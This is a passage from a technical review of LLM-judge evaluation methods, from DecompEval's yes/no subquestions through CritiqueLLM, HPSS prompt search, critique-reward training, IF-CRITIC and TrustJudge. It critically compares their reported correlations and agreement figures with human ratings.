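### Do the answers explain the score?

The subquestions could help a developer find which sentence caused a low score. To test whether they do help, Ke and colleagues sampled 200 subquestions for each of four dialogue dimensions (all but engagingness) and had three graduate students answer them. The model's answers matched the students' majority vote more than 70% of the time in every dimension. The students also rated, from 1 to 3, how well the decomposition helped them understand the final score. The average ratings ranged from 2.67 for understandability to 2.84 for naturalness.

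An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the students answered "yes". If they did so for 70% of the sentences, a program that always output "yes" would be just as accurate. The errors suggest that the model is biased toward "yes". Many involved generic sentences such as "That is true", or first-person ones that begin "I think". The model tended to accept these because they contradict nothing, while the students tended to reject them as uninformative or irrelevant. This is a serious weakness when evaluating dialogue systems, which often give bland replies.

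Even if all the answers were correct, they might not determine the score. The whole reply is still in the prompt when the model reaches the main question, so the model can score it directly without using the answers. The small losses in the ablation are consistent with this possibility. The students' ratings can't rule it out, because an explanation can be convincing without describing what the model did. A better test, which Ke and colleagues did not run, would change only the answers. If changing "no" to "yes" for the Fort-Reno sentence left the score at 0.855, that answer would have had no influence on the score.

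Other designs avoid the problem by calculating the score from the answers alone. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026), a language model answers a checklist of yes/no questions, and a separate small model, fitted to human judgments, turns the answers into a score. Because the small model receives only the answers, a user can work out how much each one contributed.

The calculation is especially simple if one "no" is enough to fail a text. For this case, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. It proves that each of the k checks answered "no" receives 1/k of the responsibility for the failure, and the others receive none. The crab-feast reply would fail, and all the responsibility would go to the Fort-Reno sentence. This establishes that the "no" decided the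 result, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

### Does splitting a judgment help?

Evaluation has since moved towards LLM judges, large language models that developers prompt or train to rate texts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a shift from single overall scores to explicit criteria that judges assess separately. Whether this brings the results closer to human judgment depends on what the designer splits into separate criteria and how the answers are combined.

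In an early test, *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) split the evaluation by several aspects of quality, such as accuracy, instead of by sentence. A model scored two competing responses on each aspect and proposed a weight for it, and ordinary code calculated the weighted sums. On 319 pairs designed to mislead judges, GPT-4's agreement with human preferences rose from 70.8% with direct scoring to 77.1%. Asking GPT-4 to explain itself before scoring gave 75.2%, so much of the gain did not require splitting.

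When the models had to combine the aspect scores themselves, agreement usually fell. ChatGPT's agreement on a set of summaries fell from 60% to 43%, while GPT-4's fell by less than two points on the misleading pairs. DecompEval also relies on the model to combine results, so these findings are a reason to try a fixed formula instead.

But a fixed formula can be too strict. Asgari and colleagues had a judge check 160 answers and summaries for claims that their sources did not support. When the judge gave a single overall verdict, it passed 80.6% of the faithful texts and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. When a text had to pass ten separate yes/no checks, the judge caught 95.0% of the unfaithful texts but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good texts (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten. When the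 judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful texts. DecompEval's final question allows similar leniency, since the crab-feast reply kept a high score despite one "no".

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested a design closer to DecompEval's, in which the judge fills in a checklist and then gives its own final verdict. They combined eight models with six ways of writing checklists, and used a checklist only where the judge had been inconsistent over ten attempts. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judge chose the better of two responses, but in none when it scored a single response, as DecompEval does. The scoring data were small and noisy, with 250 responses and a correlation between expert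 raters of only 0.35 on the easier half, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer models as judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on SummEval and Topical-Chat, both also used to test DecompEval. The models received the original rating guidelines, either as written or as a list of smaller criteria. On SummEval, the list lowered the average Kendall correlation with expert ratings from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference within the margin of error. On Topical-Chat, the Spearman correlation was 0.730 both ways. The judges gave one overall score without answering the criteria separately, so this tests only part of what DecompEval does. DecompEval's average Kendall correlation on SummEval was 0.286. The two experiments used different selections of summaries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a stronger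 model helps far more than subquestions.

Checklists make judges agree more with each other. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, a fixed list of five to eight criteria per question raised the Spearman correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared these scores with those of human experts. That comparison is necessary because judges may agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In Han and Kim's results, rewriting the criteria on which their judges disagreed most raised agreement among the judges on SummEval from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha), with no detectable change in agreement with people.

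The evidence that yes/no answers work better than finer scales is also weaker than it looks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1 (which averages performance over the categories), was about 20 points higher with two possible verdicts than with three. But random guessing on balanced data would score about 0.50 with two categories and 0.33 with three, and that 17-point gap could account for most of the difference.

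The choice of which text to split into claims can matter more than the choice to split at all. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked LLM judges whether a reference fully supported an answer, and counted omissions as faults. On questions with several correct answers, GPT-4.1 was right 56.5% of the time when it checked the answer claim by claim, 72.0% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 93.3% when it went through the reference claim by claim and looked for each point in the answer. On common misconceptions, where the fault lies in what the answer asserts, checking the answer claim by claim did about as well as judging it as a whole, and significantly better for two of the four judges. Zhang constructed the labels by cutting reference answers in half, which suits a judge that goes through the reference. On 60 examples that Zhang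 labelled by hand with a looser standard, going through the reference came last.

DecompEval makes its subquestions by splitting the generated text, so none of them can cover a fact that a summary leaves out. They are also poorly suited to judging a summary's coherence, which depends on how the sentences fit together. Consistent with this, DecompEval does much worse than UniEval on summary coherence and relevance. In dialogue, however, the subquestions helped coherence most and groundedness least, the opposite of what this reasoning would suggest. Ke and colleagues ran the ablation only on dialogue, so it is unclear whether the subquestions help or hurt when scoring summaries.

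## From scores to written critiques: CritiqueLLM and later judges

After DecompEval, Ke moved from metrics that return a number to judges that write a critique, which is an explanation with a rating or a preference. In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to write these critiques. They presented the work at the ACL conference in 2024.

### Influence and priority

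It is hard to establish how much the earlier metrics influenced CritiqueLLM. It cites DecompEval as one of six works that evaluate text by giving a model instructions, but it does not cite CTRLEval. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a paper on better prompts for judges, cites DecompEval in much the same way. So Ke's group saw DecompEval as an early example of the same kind of method as the later judges, but the citations do not show that it led to them. CritiqueLLM uses neither DecompEval's subquestions nor its formula.

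DecompEval's claim to be first is also doubtful. When Ke and colleagues posted the paper in July 2023, they called it the first work to explore instruction-tuned models for evaluating generated text without further training. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) had already done this in *GPTScore*, posted in February. They used natural-language instructions to score texts with 19 models, from the smallest FLAN-T5 (80 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). G-Eval, by Yang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, followed in March. It has GPT-4 write evaluation steps for a dimension and then follow them to rate the text. The DecompEval paper cites neither. Submissions to ACL 2023 closed in January, so the claim may have been true when Ke and colleagues first wrote it, but it was out of date by the time they published it.

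The narrower claim that DecompEval scores text differently still holds. GPTScore puts the instruction before the text and measures how probable the text then is, which makes it similar to BARTScore. DecompEval measures the probability of "yes" as the answer to a question about the text. It also uses questions about each sentence first, which neither GPTScore nor G-Eval does.

### How CritiqueLLM works

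Many developers were training their own judges on critiques from GPT-4, because GPT-4 itself was expensive and available only through OpenAI's service. Ke and colleagues thought these judges wrote vague critiques, especially without a reference. Their remedy was to have GPT-4 write critiques with a reference at hand and then rewrite them for situations without one:

1. Ke and colleagues collected requests in ten categories and answers from ten models. They checked GPT-4's answers by hand, corrected them where necessary, and used them as references.
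2. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and wrote a critique with a rating.
3. GPT-4 turned pairs of these critiques into comparisons that say which of two answers is better. It also rewrote critiques so that they no longer mention the reference but keep the details.
4. A comparison without a reference needs both conversions, so GPT-4 made each one twice, with the conversions in opposite orders. If the two versions reached different verdicts, Ke and colleagues dropped the case. This removed 7.7% of the comparisons.
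5. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the roughly 36,000 examples that remained.

Suppose an answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The original critique might point out that the reference has Canberra, while the rewritten one would state that the capital is Canberra without mentioning the reference. The rewritten critique is just as specific, but to produce it without a reference, a judge must have learned the fact. A small model often hasn't, and training it on such critiques may make it more likely to state facts it hasn't learned.

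The check in step 4 can also miss mistakes in the GPT-4 critiques. Both versions of a comparison start from the same critiques, so they can agree because they repeat the same mistake.

Like DecompEval, CritiqueLLM takes its task from an instruction and produces evidence for its score, but the evidence is now free text instead of a row of yes/no answers. CritiqueLLM also writes its rating as a number, whereas DecompEval calculated its score from probabilities. Unlike DecompEval, CritiqueLLM is trained to evaluate text. Ke and colleagues based their ten task categories mainly on those of AlignBench, their main test, so the training tasks were similar to the test tasks, although none of the test requests appeared in the training data.

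### How well it judges

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2024), again including Ke, built AlignBench from 683 Chinese requests with human-verified references. The CritiqueLLM experiments used 3,200 rated answers from eight models. These are Pearson correlations with human ratings, calculated among the answers to each request and then averaged:

| Judge | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
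| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.474 | 0.302 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 |
| ChatGLM3-6B before fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.159 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's correlations and put it ahead of much larger models. But it stayed well behind GPT-4 when scoring without references, which the rewriting was meant to improve.

The paper's claim that CritiqueLLM performs comparably to GPT-4 refers to averages for whole systems. On that measure, CritiqueLLM reached 0.995 with references, the same as GPT-4, and 0.954 without them, against GPT-4's 0.997. High figures are easy to reach here because there were only eight systems and averaging removes most of the noise. ChatGPT also reached 0.955 with references. When choosing the better of two answers without a reference, CritiqueLLM agreed with people on 58.8% of AlignBench pairs and GPT-4 on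 70.3%. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. On LLMEval, the test set least like CritiqueLLM's training data, both models agreed with people on about 51% of pairs.

The explanations seem to matter more here than the subquestions did in DecompEval. When Ke and colleagues removed them from the training data, the correlation fell from 0.555 to 0.509 with references and from 0.366 to 0.332 without. Agreement on pairs fell by 10 points with references and 7 without. Ke and colleagues compare the explanations to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. But a model trained without explanations also sees far less text about what makes an answer good, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of reasoning before scoring.

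A written critique has a use that a score lacks, because a model can revise its answer in response. Ke and colleagues gave ChatGPT critiques of its own answers, asked it to revise them, and had GPT-4 score the results with references:

| Source of the critiques | Overall | Professional knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | Chinese understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 6.385 | 5.824 | 5.318 | 6.160 | 6.000 |
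| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 6.353 | 5.045 | 5.760 | 6.063 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 6.588 | 4.455 | 6.200 | 6.563 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 | 6.765 | 5.136 | 6.000 | 5.315 |

CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the overall score almost as much as GPT-4's did, but lowered scores in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese understanding. Ke and colleagues examined the failures and found that the critiques were wrong about the reasoning in the answers. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score even more. The overall gain of 0.145 is small, and GPT-4 is not a neutral scorer because it also wrote the critiques CritiqueLLM was trained on.

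Ke and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour texts from its own base model. They suggest using several judges with different base models and leave a real solution to future work. The risk was lower for DecompEval in 2023, when few of the systems it scored resembled FLAN-T5, but today the same few model families often supply both the judge and the texts.

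### Finding a better prompt

Fine-tuning is expensive, but a developer can also improve a judge by changing its prompt. HPSS automates the search for a better prompt. Wen and colleagues identified eight factors that vary between judges' prompts: the rating scale, the number of rated examples, the source of the criteria, the position of the explanation, the order of the prompt's parts, and whether the judge uses a reference it wrote itself, evaluation steps in the style of G-Eval, or criteria made up for each text. The options combine into 12,960 prompts, too many to test them all against human ratings.

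HPSS starts with a standard prompt and tries every change to a single factor, which takes 21 tests including the original. From the results it estimates each option's advantage A, meaning how much the option raises the correlation with human ratings compared with the average option for that factor. It then tries 50 more prompts. Some of them are the untried combinations with the highest total advantage. The others change one factor in a prompt that already works well, and the search favours changes with a high value of

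B = A(new option) − A(old option) + λ × √(ln t / M)

where t is the number of steps so far, M is how often the search has used the new option, and λ sets the weight of the last term. That term gives rarely tried options another chance, in case the first test underrated them.

Wen and colleagues tested HPSS on all four of DecompEval's datasets and a set of stories. They used half of each dataset for the search and the other half for testing, whereas the 2023 figures cover the full datasets. UniEval appears in both papers, so it gives an idea of how much this matters. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over the dimensions:

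| Texts | DecompEval (2023) | GPT-4o-mini, standard prompt | GPT-4o-mini, HPSS prompt | UniEval in 2023 | UniEval in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.359 | 0.432 | 0.564 | 0.474 | 0.493 |
| Dialogue | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.740 | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| Restaurants | 0.293 | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.279 | 0.276 |
| Hotels | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.275 |

UniEval's results differ by at most 0.02, so the split explains little of the improvement over DecompEval. The standard prompt gives the fairer comparison, because HPSS fits its prompts to human ratings, which DecompEval never used. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, still beats DecompEval on all four sets. Trained metrics remain useful, since on summary coherence UniEval reached 0.623, ahead of GPT-4o-mini with either the standard prompt (0.481) or the HPSS prompt (0.601).

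In these searches, asking for an explanation before or after the rating made little difference on average. This seems to conflict with CritiqueLLM's ablation, but explanations may be useful as training material and add less when a capable model rates short texts. Asking the judge to write its own reference answer along with the rating was the most harmful option.

A prompt that works for one judge may not suit another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million ratings from four open-weight judges, using nine kinds of prompt and 27 languages. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in the ratings, the prompt for 1.2%, and the particular combination of judge and prompt for 5.6%. Translating the prompt into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered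 Aya Expanse's by 0.32.

Some of this comes from Gemma's unusually low ratings with the basic prompt, which Mehrabi and colleagues used as the baseline for measuring the effect of translation. Most of the texts were also human-written references, so a higher rating is not necessarily more accurate. Their comparison with human ratings of translations, mostly involving African languages, is better evidence. Gemma's ratings correlated slightly better with the human ratings under a translated prompt (0.455) than under an English prompt that assigned the judge an expert role (0.423), but Aya's correlated much worse (0.219, compared with 0.404).

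### Rewarding critiques that help

The losses in logic and mathematics show that a detailed critique can still make an answer worse. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), including Ke, therefore train a critic based on how well its critiques improve answers. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer makes five revisions for each critique. Another model compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order, which gives ten verdicts per critique. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the critique's reward. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8.

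They compared this method, called RCO, with training on critiques that a judge model preferred. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, five models initially got 42.1% right on average. With LLaMA-3-8B as the critic, 58.1% of the revised answers were right before any critic training, 60.8% after training on preferred critiques, and 71.0% after RCO. These gains don't depend on a judge model's preferences, but they don't prove that the critic became better at finding errors. A critic that solved the problem and stated the solution would receive the same reward, and three of the five answering models came from the older LLaMA-2 family.

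Yu and colleagues also asked people to compare the two trained critics on 200 answers. People preferred RCO's critique in 38% of cases and its rival's in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. In dialogue, people preferred the rival's critiques. Readers' approval of a critique is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness.

### Splitting the instruction

IF-CRITIC, published at ACL 2026, returns to decomposition, but it splits the instruction instead of the text, which DecompEval split. If the instruction is to describe a café in under 50 words, in a cheerful tone, without mentioning prices, one model turns it into a checklist of three constraints. A second model, the critic, gives an explanation and a yes/no verdict for every constraint in one pass. The score is the share of constraints the response meets, so a response that mentions prices but meets the other two constraints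 gets 2/3.

This design avoids two weaknesses of DecompEval because the checks can catch omissions in the response and the verdicts alone determine the score. Its drawback is that every constraint counts the same, so going one word over the limit lowers the score as much as getting the tone entirely wrong.

Wen and colleagues trained the critic on critiques from DeepSeek-R1, after two other models had checked them. Language models count badly, so for length limits they had a program count the words or characters and told DeepSeek-R1 to revise its critique accordingly. Then they compared IF-CRITIC, which has 14 billion parameters, with two leading general models of the time. The scores are F1 averaged over the "followed" and "not followed" categories, and each general model has the prompting style that suited it better overall:

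| Test set | IF-CRITIC | Gemini-3-Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 0.867 | 0.816 | 0.832 |
| CFBench | 0.861 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| TRACE | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| Multi-IF | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.849 |

IF-CRITIC's lead in the average depends on EvalCritic, which Wen and colleagues drew from their own collection of instructions. On the other three sets, Gemini-3-Pro averages 0.871 and IF-CRITIC 0.865. IF-CRITIC did worst relative to its rivals on Multi-IF, where a program rather than a person decides whether a response meets each constraint. Coming this close to much more expensive models is still useful, especially for training, which can require millions of judgments. Training with IF-CRITIC as the judge raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the first turn of Multi-IF from 76.1% to 81.9%. Training with the larger QwQ-32B as the judge raised it to 78.6%,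 and each step took about three times as long. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that IF-CRITIC may share the usual biases of model judges, including self-preference and a bias toward long answers.

They also report that IF-CRITIC picked the better of two responses in 88% to 98% of cases, far ahead of other specialized judges. This comparison excluded every pair that IF-CRITIC scored equally. A score that counts constraints is prone to ties, which matter when a developer needs to rank several responses. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), including Ke, built IF-RewardBench to test this kind of ranking. For each instruction, it records which response is better in every pair, and a judge has to rank them all. They found significant deficiencies in current judges. They also found that results on IF-RewardBench track a judge's usefulness in later tasks more closely than results on older benchmarks do.

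Ke's most recent work as first author, DyBenchEval (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluates test questions written by language models. Some developers generate new questions this way because models may have seen published ones during training. DyBenchEval scores the questions and their answers for coherence, correctness and diversity, over four subject areas and seven tasks. All three qualities matter, since varied and well-written questions can still come with wrong answers. Experiments on 11 models found deficiencies in how they write tests across subjects and tasks.

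### Back to probabilities

When a judge writes "4", the user can't tell whether it was nearly certain or almost wrote "5". Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, recover this information by reading the probability of every possible rating and taking the average:

score = Σ s × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of rating s, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a judge gives one text a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and gives another text 60% and 40% chances of the same ratings, the written rating is 4 for both, but their averages are 4.1 and 4.4. TrustJudge also has the judge rate texts out of 100, then converts the ratings back to the original scale.

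With only two ratings, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", this average is the same as DecompEval's score. The TrustJudge paper cites nothing by Ke, so its citations show no direct influence. It starts from G-Eval, which also averages ratings by probability but, according to Wang and colleagues, does not rescale the probabilities.

They measured how often a judge's ratings of two texts conflict with its verdict when it compares the same texts directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, written ratings conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, G-Eval's scores in 15.8%, and TrustJudge's in 14.9%. G-Eval, published in 2023, therefore already provided most of the improvement. Some of the improvement is automatic, because equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and averages are rarely equal. Accuracy improved much less. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to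 the human-verified score than the written rating was in only 51.8% of cases.
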